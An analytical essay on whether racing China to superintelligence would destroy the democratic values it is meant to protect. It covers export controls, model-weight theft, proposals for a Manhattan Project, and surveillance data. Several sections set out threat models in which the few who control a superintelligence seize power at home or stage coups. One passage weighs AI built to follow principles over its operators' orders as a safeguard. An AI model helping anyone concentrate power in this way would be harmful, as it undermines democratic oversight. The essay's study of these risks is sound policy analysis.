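# The argument that racing against autocracy sacrifices the values it defends

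## The AI contest with China and the values invoked to justify it

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence are nearly all American or Chinese, and since about 2017 American officials and executives have spoken of a race between the two countries. Many of them make the racing argument, which holds that democracies must reach the most advanced AI before China does because freedom may not survive if an autocracy gets there first. Critics respond with the self-defeat argument, which holds that a democracy would adopt secrecy, surveillance and state direction of its companies to win such a race, and that these measures would destroy the values that make winning worthwhile.

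In this debate, an autocracy is a government in which voters cannot remove the rulers, and courts and the press cannot effectively check them. A liberal democracy elects its rulers and constrains them through law, courts, a free press and individual rights. The autocracy nearly everyone has in mind is China under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

The self-defeat argument applies only to people who want to win the AI race for the sake of freedom, so its force depends largely on what advocates of racing say they are fighting for.

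### Chips, models and who is ahead

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. Superintelligence, a further stage, is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading American developer, prefers a more exact threshold, which he calls "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he defined it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at once. He thought in January 2026 that it might be only a year or two away.

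All of this takes computing power, or "compute". Developers need hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, first to train a model and then to run it for users, and models have improved predictably as developers used more compute. American firms, Nvidia above all, design the best chips, factories mostly in Taiwan make them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The US government takes advantage of this narrow supply chain by using export controls to keep the most advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, out of China. According to Chhabra (2025), in Senate subcommittee testimony titled *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, the first Trump administration started with the equipment, and the Biden administration greatly widened the rules in October 2022. Chhabra, who heads national security at Anthropic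 and earlier advised the Biden White House on technology, supports the controls.

Chhabra estimated that the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American designs outnumbered Chinese ones by perhaps a hundred to one. But China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and it has more science and engineering graduates and a far larger manufacturing base.

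Chinese developers also have ways around the chip shortage. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, describes smuggling and the renting of American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. In one smuggling case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. US law did not restrict the renting when the paper was published. A third route is distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this to American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

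The size of the United States' lead depends on how it is measured. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then a leading Chinese model, on a suite of benchmarks and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Three months later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had overtaken Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, which orders models by users' votes, at 40% lower cost. The headline was too strong, because Opus 4.8 had ceased to be Anthropic's flagship in June, and UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks.

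Two more estimates from the autumn seem to conflict. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Both may be right, because a 3 percent gap in test scores could take most of a year to close if the last few points are the slowest to gain. In late 2026, the United States most likely leads by several months to most of a year in capability, and by much more in chips. China's strength is its number of strong AI companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, compares three American companies at the frontier with a changing group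 of dozens in China.

It is less clear whether China is running the same race. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that Beijing's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human ability in every area). The Chinese government also has not pooled the country's chips, as a serious state drive for AGI would require. Anthropic considers the word "race" misleading because there is no finish line, and prefers to speak of a continuing contest for advantage. But even if China is not racing toward AGI today, it could start, and most advocates of racing consider that possibility reason enough to race.

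### What winning is for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Much of its chapter on China, *The free world must prevail*, is about military power. He argues that superintelligence would give its owner enough of an advantage to overpower every rival, including nuclear powers. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition had 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 on the Iraqi side. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because automated researchers would make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

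He then argues that a dictator with this technology would have robot soldiers and police that obey perfectly and AI systems that check every citizen for disloyalty. The coups and uprisings that ended earlier tyrannies would no longer be possible.

Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", so his case for the democracies winning does not rest on the superiority of American values. He trusts experiment, competition and the correction of errors, through which a free society can discover its mistakes and change course. He also grants that anyone who held superintelligence would be sorely tempted to crush dissent with it. That includes an American government, and he offers only the hope that the country's constitutional tradition will hold.

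Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a shorter version of the case in the Washington Post in July 2024. He argued that either the United States and its allies would lead and spread the benefits of AI widely, or authoritarian governments would use the technology to entrench and extend their power, with no third option. OpenAI drew the same contrast the next year in a document advising the Trump administration, which set "American-led AI built on democratic principles" against autocratic AI. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document, accompanying every request OpenAI made, including one for looser copyright rules for training data.

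The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". One passage covers protecting free speech and American values in frontier models, but most of the plan is about building data centres, removing regulation and getting other countries to adopt American technology.

Amodei has worked out the political side furthest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, he proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would also defend each other and spread the economic gains of AI among themselves. To join, a country would have to renounce AI-powered repression and put legal safeguards in place at home. Less democratic states could join later if they met the standard, and ideally the whole world would. The plan reflects a fear he described in January, in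 a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted: "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me."

By September, Amodei no longer wanted maximum speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower progress, with limits agreed among companies in democratic countries and, as far as possible, an understanding with authoritarian governments. But he kept the core of the racing argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a halt to development, partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build AI first. He would also keep the export controls while Washington talks to Beijing about safety.

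### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic published the fullest picture of what winning and losing might look like, in the form of two scenarios for 2028.

In the good scenario, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so China doesn't get the abilities the United States has in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set the rules for AI. Most of the world runs on American systems, American networks are harder to break into, and the lead deters aggression. The lead also attracts allies and talent, which extends it further, and gives Washington leverage to bargain with Beijing over safety.

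In the bad scenario, the United States has done little. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting them faster in its economy, army and hacking units. Huawei and Alibaba gain influence in poorer countries by selling them cheap, good-enough systems. Because the two sides are so close, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. AI also makes repression easier, because a regime no longer needs large numbers of people willing to carry it out.

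The two differ mostly in chips and access to models. Both take American democracy as given. Anthropic lists "resilience", a country's ability to stay politically stable through the economic upheaval, as one of four fronts in the competition, but leaves it for another occasion. The paper also assumes that a lead can reinforce itself, because more compute yields better methods and better AI helps build its successor.

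These advocates have financial interests as well as convictions. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the Chinese companies they want Washington to restrain or outrun, and Aschenbrenner went on to found a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. Transformer emphasises such ties. They are a good reason to check the advocates' estimates of Chinese progress, but a self-interested person can still be right that an autocracy with superintelligence would be a catastrophe.

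### The values at stake

Five values recur in these writings, under varying names.

1. Free elections. Anthropic wants "democratically elected governments" to be responsible for how AI develops, and the ruler Aschenbrenner fears most is one whom nobody can ever remove.
2. Limits on government. Amodei has in mind the legal machinery that democracies built up over centuries. His American examples include the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army as a police force.
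3. Privacy. AI could comb through data that is already widely available and infer the innermost details of every citizen's life, which Amodei says current civil liberties law never contemplated. Anthropic's example of where this leads is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and the monitoring of communications.
4. Free speech, including the freedom to organise against the government. Censorship and the repression of dissidents come first in Anthropic's list of what the CCP already does with AI.
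5. Plural centres of power. Aschenbrenner speaks of preserving a "raucous plurality". Amodei's version is more institutional: he worries that AI will soon be too capable for anyone to entrust it wholly to governments or wholly to companies, and wants checks on both.

All five concern how power works inside a country, not how much power it has, so a state could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals while losing every one. Amodei sees this danger. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

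Not everyone who wants to beat China shares these concerns. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) separates the contest for power from the underlying moral contest. He finds that the most common outlook in Washington is what he calls breakaway dominance, the belief that if the United States gets far enough ahead, its values will spread by themselves, as British institutions followed the steam engine. Drexel, a critic of Beijing and a fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute, doubts that this will happen. American engineers designed the internet to be open, but the CCP turned China's part of it into a tool for surveillance and censorship.

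The self-defeat argument still applies to people who believe in breakaway dominance. They expect the winner's values to spread, and if the United States gave up its liberal values on the way to winning, it would have none left to spread. But some people want American primacy for its own sake. When David Sacks was the White House's AI adviser, he defined victory as the situation in which "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A country could reach that goal whatever the condition of its elections, courts and press. People who want only that may have other reasons to avoid secrecy or surveillance, such as cost or inefficiency, but they would not be sacrificing the purpose of the race by accepting either.

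## The argument step by step

For those who want to win for the sake of freedom, the self-defeat argument runs in five steps:

1. Winning the AI race matters because it would protect certain values, such as free elections, limits on government and privacy.
2. Competing hard enough to win requires security measures, or brings them about. These are secrecy, surveillance and state direction of companies.
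3. Security measures damage those values.
4. The damage lasts after the race is over.
5. So victory loses much or all of its point.

Steps 1 to 4 are premises and step 5 is the conclusion. The premises are different kinds of claims, so different evidence would refute each.

### What would refute each premise

Premise 1 is a moral claim about what makes victory worth having. No fact about China or AI can refute it, but it fails for anyone with a different reason to race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) distinguish two reasons. A nation may race out of self-interest, because its security and prosperity depend on who builds AGI first, or on the moral ground that the world would be much better off if it won. The self-defeat argument mostly threatens the moral reason, since people whose own government reads their messages still have an interest in not being conquered.

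Premise 2 combines two causal claims. The first is that a democracy can't win without security measures. A realistic plan for winning in the open would refute this claim. The second is that racing produces the measures whether or not they help, because fear makes them easy to adopt. As Werner (2024) describes in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, once the relevant officials accept that a Chinese lead in AI threatens the nation's existence, extraordinary measures that were hard to justify begin to look legitimate and even necessary. She cites the nationalisation of American physics during the Manhattan Project and the Cold War, when many physicists had to comply or step aside.

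It matters which of the two claims is true, because a democracy that needs the measures to win risks defeat if it refuses them. If the measures are only a by-product of fear, the democracy can drop them without losing anything, and the argument is then an objection to one way of racing, not to racing itself.

Premise 2 is mostly a forecast for now, and the evidence so far is mixed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect racing to promote secrecy, but they don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a critic of the big technology companies, found that industry and national security figures were using talk of a race to resist regulation. State support for AI was growing, but these people were not asking for state control. Around 2020 a paper from Harvard's Belfer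 Center complained that in some arenas the United States "willfully forfeits the race" because of its constitution and its values. This suggests that a democracy can choose to keep its constitutional limits even when they put it at a disadvantage.

Premise 3 is also causal, but it includes a judgement about what counts as damage. Background checks at a data centre affect the people who work there, while a programme that reads everyone's messages affects the whole country. To refute the premise for a given measure, a critic would have to show that elections, courts and the press work as well with the measure as without it.

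Some state power may protect the values. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, borrow the economists Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which free societies balance a capable state against individual liberty. They argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, producing either a despotic state with far better surveillance or a state that loses its legitimacy to private groups with their own AGI. A government that left AI companies entirely alone to avoid despotism might be too weak to govern them.

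There is historical evidence for and against premise 4, because some governments kept emergency powers after the danger had passed and others gave them up. But AI may not follow the record of earlier emergencies, so the premise also needs a mechanism. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, usefully argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Elections, lawsuits and leaks to the press have reversed abuses before. Unless something disables them, premises 1 to 3 show only that victory would sacrifice the values it was meant to defend for a while.

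### Three arguments under one name

Critics who say that racing would destroy what it defends may mean any of three things.

In the institutional version, the one that uses all five steps, security measures damage democratic institutions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe one way this happens. A racing country hides its research so that competitors can't copy it, which leaves the public without the information it needs to hold anyone to account.

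In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) sees something like this already happening. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which AI companies voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain frontier models. The National Security Agency picks the models through a classified process, and officials showed the detailed rules privately to a handful of companies. Stanger compares this with China, where the internet regulator also reviews models before release and settles the real terms in private with a few national champions. A democracy that centralises control of AI, she writes, has "conceded the terms of the competition before running it". The comparison is fair on secrecy, but the American scheme is voluntary and a classified test falls short of a broken court or a rigged election, so her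 example supports premise 2 better than premise 3.

The standing version is about hypocrisy. A state that spies on its citizens to beat an autocracy loses its standing to object when the autocracy spies on its own. This is a moral claim that doesn't depend on wrecked institutions or lasting damage, so one programme of mass surveillance might be enough, even if the courts later shut it down. The American diplomat George Kennan gave a related warning in 1946, that the greatest danger in coping with Soviet communism was becoming like it.

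It also proves less, since a hypocrite can still be right. Chinese repression is no more acceptable if Washington loses the right to complain about it. But that loss would cause practical problems for a plan like Amodei's, because a country that practises AI-powered repression could hardly lead a coalition that requires its members to renounce it.

In the power version, the methods don't matter, because a country could win the race with open research, full privacy and no state direction and still end up with a kind of power that no democracy can survive. The idea is older than the AI debate. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) discussed technologies that appear to require particular political relationships, or at least to be strongly compatible with them. It quoted the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who thought that safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible only in a totalitarian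 state. France has since drawn most of its electricity from reactors for decades and is still a democracy, so claims that a technology dictates a political system deserve some suspicion.

People who don't distinguish between the three versions tend to propose the wrong remedy. A law that ends surveillance powers after five years addresses much of the institutional version, but not the power version, because those who hold the power could use it to ignore the law. Restraint in methods protects a state's standing but doesn't address the power version either. To do that, a country would have to spread control of the AI widely, build it to refuse illegal orders, or not build it.

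### The few who control a superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman (2024) give the fullest statement of the power version for AI in section 3.3 of *The Manhattan Trap*. It is part of an internal critique, in which they borrow two of their opponents' assumptions and ask what else follows. The first is Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, enough to overpower every rival. The second is that states are rational, understand this, and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't argue that either assumption is true. Someone who rejects the assumptions can ignore the critique, but an advocate of racing who relies on them can't call them far-fetched.

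From these assumptions they derive three dangers: a rival might attack before the project succeeds, its builders might lose control of the AI, and power might concentrate at home. They argue that power might concentrate because a superintelligence that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could also defeat anyone inside the United States. Only a few people would control it, whether in a company, at the head of a government project or in some part of the national security establishment. Those few would have the same advantage over the rest of the country that the country had over its enemies, which makes a successful coup "far more likely". Liberal democracy would then depend on their goodwill and competence.

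As a possible safeguard, Katzke and Futerman consider a superintelligence that follows moral or constitutional principles over its operators' instructions, just as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. But designing such a system takes political philosophy and institutional design as well as engineering, and a race may leave too little time and openness for the work. Liberal democracy also grew out of a republican tradition of limiting power, and they doubt that this or any other safeguard could limit a power this large. If nothing can, the best outcome may be enlightened despotism.

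The argument's last step is that racing undermines the "normative authority" the United States would have for doing it, because a race would produce superintelligence quickly, in secret and without public input, and would probably not preserve democracy. This resembles the standing version, but it rests on an unaccountable process and its likely result, so it would hold even if China's methods were completely different.

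Other writers have taken up the argument. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower "*internal* dictators", and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups" by whoever controls the system. Both cite Katzke and Futerman, so they endorse the argument more than they independently support it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) applies the same kind of critique to Amodei. He asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

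The weakest step in Katzke and Futerman's argument is the inference that a superintelligence able to defeat foreign armies would also threaten democracy at home. The US military could already overpower Congress and the courts, but it has never tried. Strength alone doesn't end a democracy, because many people would have to carry out the orders and some would refuse. The obedient robot soldiers and police that Aschenbrenner fears in a dictator's hands could change that, and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list them among the ways AI could concentrate power within countries. The argument therefore depends less on how much power superintelligence gives than on whether its controllers still need other people's cooperation.

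Whether a decisive advantage over other countries lets anyone dominate at home also depends on who else at home has comparable AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a decisive advantage may take a very large gap in capability, in which case a leader only slightly ahead couldn't dominate anyone. Suppose three American companies and the Pentagon each had a superintelligence of similar strength. The United States could be far ahead of China while none of the four could overpower the others. Katzke and Futerman assume a single set of controllers. A crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would make that more likely, but a decisive advantage doesn't by itself imply it.

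An advocate of racing could instead give up the assumption that the winner gains a decisive advantage, but this would weaken the case for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that losing would then be much less frightening, because the losers could jointly resist the winner and might catch up in time. This response suits people who want an ordinary technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman accept a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence.

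### Pointless or only dangerous

The subtitle of *The Manhattan Trap* calls the race "self-defeating", but section 3.3 concludes only that a US victory is "unlikely" to preserve liberal democracy. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the same argument, is blunter, though it still qualifies its main claim with "likely". It asks how Congress could oversee an agency that controlled a superintelligence, or how courts could enforce their rulings against it, and predicts that the traditional limits on executive power would become "merely advisory".

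If an American victory would probably lead to disaster, that is a good reason to fear winning, but whether winning is pointless depends on how it compares with losing. Let *p* be the probability that liberal democracy survives an American victory, and *q* the probability that it survives a Chinese one. For someone who cares only about democracy, an American victory is pointless if *p* is no higher than *q*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 20% and *q* is 5%. Democracy would probably not survive an American victory, but it would still be four times as likely to survive that as a Chinese victory.

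Katzke and Futerman argue that *p* is low. They don't argue that *q* is as high as *p*, and in their model being at an adversary's total mercy is a worst-case outcome. Their case depends on the probability that democracy survives if neither side builds superintelligence, which they think is much higher than *p*. That would make racing worse than mutual restraint, but not pointless. They accept this when they describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but does better to race if the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, however, are unsure whether a country should race even if it were certain that its rival would, partly because human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory.

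It also matters how much of the values would survive. If the sacrifice is total, victory leaves nothing of them, so defeat can't be worse for them and doesn't need to be examined. A partial sacrifice leaves something, so victory has to be compared with defeat. Suppose the United States wins with secret laboratories and broad surveillance, but still holds free elections and obeys its courts. It has given up privacy and some public control over AI. Whether the victory was worth having depends not only on these losses but also on what a Chinese victory would have done to those elections and courts, and on how long each loss would last.

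The institutional version usually describes partial losses, since security measures can do serious harm without closing every court and newspaper. The power version describes something closest to a total loss, because people with unlimited power at home could take away everyone else's freedoms whenever they chose. How complete the loss is depends largely on which value matters most. Aschenbrenner prizes a free society's ability to discover and correct its mistakes. By that standard, a heavy loss of privacy is a partial sacrifice if voters can later reverse it, but rule by a small group they can't remove is close to a total one, even if the group rules kindly.

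### Four replies and a way out

Defenders of racing have four replies available, and each attacks a different step.

They can deny premise 2 and say that security measures are not needed. Stanger, who rejects the usual arms-race reasoning, makes a good case for this. She argues that an autocracy is already set up to concentrate power and loses nothing at home by doing so, but it can't copy a democracy's pluralism without losing control. A democracy should therefore compete by staying pluralistic. Her argument is plausible, but she gives no example of a country that won a technological race this way.

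Supporters of racing can deny premise 4 by saying that the measures are temporary. The usual way to make them temporary is a sunset clause, which ends a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

Those who reject the argument can also deny premise 3 for a chosen set of measures, by saying that those measures are limited. A government might guard model files and chip designs closely without monitoring its citizens' messages. Amodei's demand that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their adversaries is an example of this reply.

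These replies all concern methods, so they don't address the power version. The remaining reply, which does, is to accept the premises but reject the conclusion, on the ground that even a badly damaged democracy is better than losing. Elgan (2026), in *Let’s compete with China on AI social impact*, quotes an extreme form of it from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Taken literally, this means giving up premise 1, because the values that made victory worth having would not matter either. The sensible form compares the damage to democracy with defeat, which requires an estimate of how bad defeat would be. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning about what can happen without one. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" treated defeat as worse than nuclear war, and similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit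 risk of losing control of AI.

If the United States and China agreed to hold back from superintelligence, neither would need security measures to win a race, and neither would create the power that Katzke and Futerman fear. But an agreement needs Beijing's consent and a way for each side to check on the other, whereas a democracy can refuse security measures on its own.

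## Whether competing requires secrecy, surveillance and state direction

A democracy loses nothing by refusing security measures if it can win the race without them. People who think it can't usually cite espionage, the scale of the effort, or China's freer use of its citizens' data.

### Spies and stolen models

A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Training may cost billions of dollars, but anyone who copies the file has the model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes a second target for theft, the "algorithmic secrets" that let a developer get more out of the same chips. He expected that having these secrets would be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power, whereas export controls might triple what Chinese developers pay for computing power. Yet in 2024, he wrote, thousands of people had access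 to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks.

Companies could fix many of their security problems themselves. Aschenbrenner points to quantitative trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and he thinks only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough. He calls for state involvement in a harder case, where stealing a model is Chinese intelligence's top priority. A security expert told him that China would probably succeed even against an all-out private effort, and that reducing its chance of success below 10% would take more or less a government project. Such a project would cut data centres off from outside networks and guard them like military bases. Researchers would need security clearances, work in sealed rooms, and accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

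One unnamed expert is weak evidence for these claims, but others hold a similar view. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the research organisation RAND found that stopping a determined state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government assistance. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk, puts most developers at security level 2 or 3, while stopping the most capable states requires level 5. Reaching level 5 could take five years of research, which is too long if Amodei's "powerful AI" is a year or two away.

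Government assistance is much less than government control, though. The same summary suggests a public-private partnership. In a later chapter, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner goes further and predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading laboratories will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. He expects an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than literal nationalisation. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but also argues that security alone is almost enough to require it.

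His other reasons have less to do with beating China. He doesn't want a chief executive to command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon ever built, and he doubts that startups would handle its dangers responsibly. Both concerns would exist even without a rival. A democracy that took control of superintelligence for those reasons might be making a mistake, but it wouldn't be sacrificing its values to win a race.

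Aschenbrenner also warned in 2024 that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and Chinese models still trail. The best-documented ways Chinese developers keep up are smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, not stolen weights. Successful espionage can stay hidden, and the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that China was already downloading all the American laboratories' research and code every night. If he was right, Chinese developers have had the secrets for years and are still behind, so something else must be holding them back, even if they would be further behind without the theft.

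*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, considers which hard step in AI development the United States could stop China from repeating. The best candidate is probably making advanced chips, which are much harder to reproduce than the software built around a model. Chips also limit what a thief can do with a stolen model, because running millions of copies takes enormous computing power.

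Tight security also slows research. *Implications of the AI security gap* expects state-proof protection to slow it a lot, including research on safety. Aschenbrenner answers that keeping 90% of the pace is better than keeping the full pace and having everything stolen. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, so each of them underinvests in security. This is a good argument for a law that holds every frontier developer to the same security standard, but a weak one for merging them.

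### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The best-known official proposal for state direction came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The first item in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Cleveland (2024) announced in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* that the commissioners had approved the report unanimously.

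The project's name is more dramatic than its content. The Commission asked Congress for authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for a "DX rating" for AI supplies, which would oblige suppliers to fill the project's orders ahead of others. It didn't ask for secret sites or a government laboratory. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios in *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch.

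It is also unclear what rival project this one would be racing. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the Commission's evidence "threadbare", and later testimony supports the criticism. Chan (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, told a House committee that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman made a similar claim to the Commission's in 2017. He told US intelligence officials that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China, and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

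The original Manhattan Project built a weapon that no company would have built for itself, whereas frontier AI has plenty of private investors. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* notes that industry, not government, produces the vast majority of breakthroughs. Some advocates still want a larger state role. Tech Policy Press' *Who's Afraid of the PRC* describes a report in which the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank with industry funding, urges the United States to adopt "key elements of the China model", with more government capital and involvement.

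The Commission has since given more attention to other problems. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins by recommending a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper, attributes China's strength to cheap open models that spread through factories, logistics networks and robotics. A crash programme to build AGI would do little to counter that strength.

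### Whether surveillance data gives China an advantage

The claim that protecting privacy is a competitive disadvantage predates concerns about the theft of AI model weights. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) provide the best evidence for the claim that competing requires surveillance. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those the firms had won. Police contracts matter because a firm that analyses street video for the police can train its algorithms on the footage, then use the data or the algorithms in products for shops and other businesses.

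Firms that win police contracts may be better or better connected than other firms, so the economists compared winners with each other. They called a contract "data-rich" if it came from a prefecture with more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median, and "data-scarce" otherwise. They measured how much each firm's software releases rose after its first police contract, and whether the rise was larger when that contract was data-rich.

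Over three years, a data-rich contract led to about 1.9 more commercial products (plus or minus about 1.1) than a data-scarce one, a 20.2% increase on the pre-contract level. Government products also rose, by 2.9, or 51.9%, so work for the police didn't crowd out work for private customers. Firms with the two kinds of contract had shown no difference in output beforehand, and the result held when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections might matter most.

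The effect is probably real, but the study has limits. Beraja and colleagues inferred firms' access to data from the number of cameras and didn't observe what the firms received. They measured innovation roughly, by counting products. They also compared Chinese firms with one another, not China with a democracy, and they leave open whether surveillance states have an advantage in AI overall. They note that giving data to selected firms could discourage new competitors and slow the whole sector.

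The team's later work strengthens the evidence linking repression to this industry. IEEE Spectrum's *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* reports their finding that police purchases of facial recognition predict less unrest, and that the firms that sold it later registered more software and exported more. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* describes a possible "inherent and decisive advantage" for authoritarian states, but only in facial recognition. A democracy might not want to win in that field. "Second place sounds more than fine", The Intercept remarked in a 2019 article about Tianjin's cameras.

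Facial recognition is close to the ideal case for the claim that competing requires surveillance, because the product needs the kind of data that police footage provides. Large language models learn mostly from text and code, which street cameras don't supply. Anthropic lists "plenty of data" among China's strengths but still thinks Chinese laboratories can't compete without more computing power. A democracy can also supply useful public data without watching its citizens. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the benefits of government data could extend to satellite and health data, although health records need strong privacy protection.

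The security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the claim before language models dominated the field, in *AI Can Thrive in Open Societies*, on his site Schneier on Security. He argued that more data doesn't automatically make a better system, because the data has to be relevant and varied, and because progress depends on better algorithms and better ways to judge their results. He pointed out that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned from a huge number of human games, while its successor AlphaZero used none and improved by playing against itself.

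Schneier also argued that AI needs neither a massive government laboratory nor the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, since open research would beat secret research. This argument has held up less well than his argument about surveillance, which has been right so far. Aschenbrenner observed that by 2024 the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances and academics contributed little at the frontier. But the companies became secretive to protect themselves from competitors, without any order from the government.

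### Measures aimed at China and measures aimed at home

Anthropic attributes the American lead in computing power to innovation by companies in the United States and allied countries, and to export controls that three administrations maintained. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another estimate is that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. In *AI American Dream*, written for the Hudson Institute, Feith calls computing power China's "principal chokepoint".

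Anthropic recommends closing the loopholes in chip controls, stopping distillation and exporting American AI. These measures make up most of a plan for winning without secrecy. They don't solve the problem of stolen model weights, but none of them requires the government to read citizens' messages or run an AI laboratory.

Measures aimed at China also affect some people in the United States. Chip controls limit what American companies may sell. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities to stop Chinese developers from renting chips abroad. AI developers have to look for suspicious accounts to stop distillation, and Anthropic wants them to share what they find with each other and with the government. The Commission's 2024 list would require Americans to notify the government of more of their investments in China, including passive ones.

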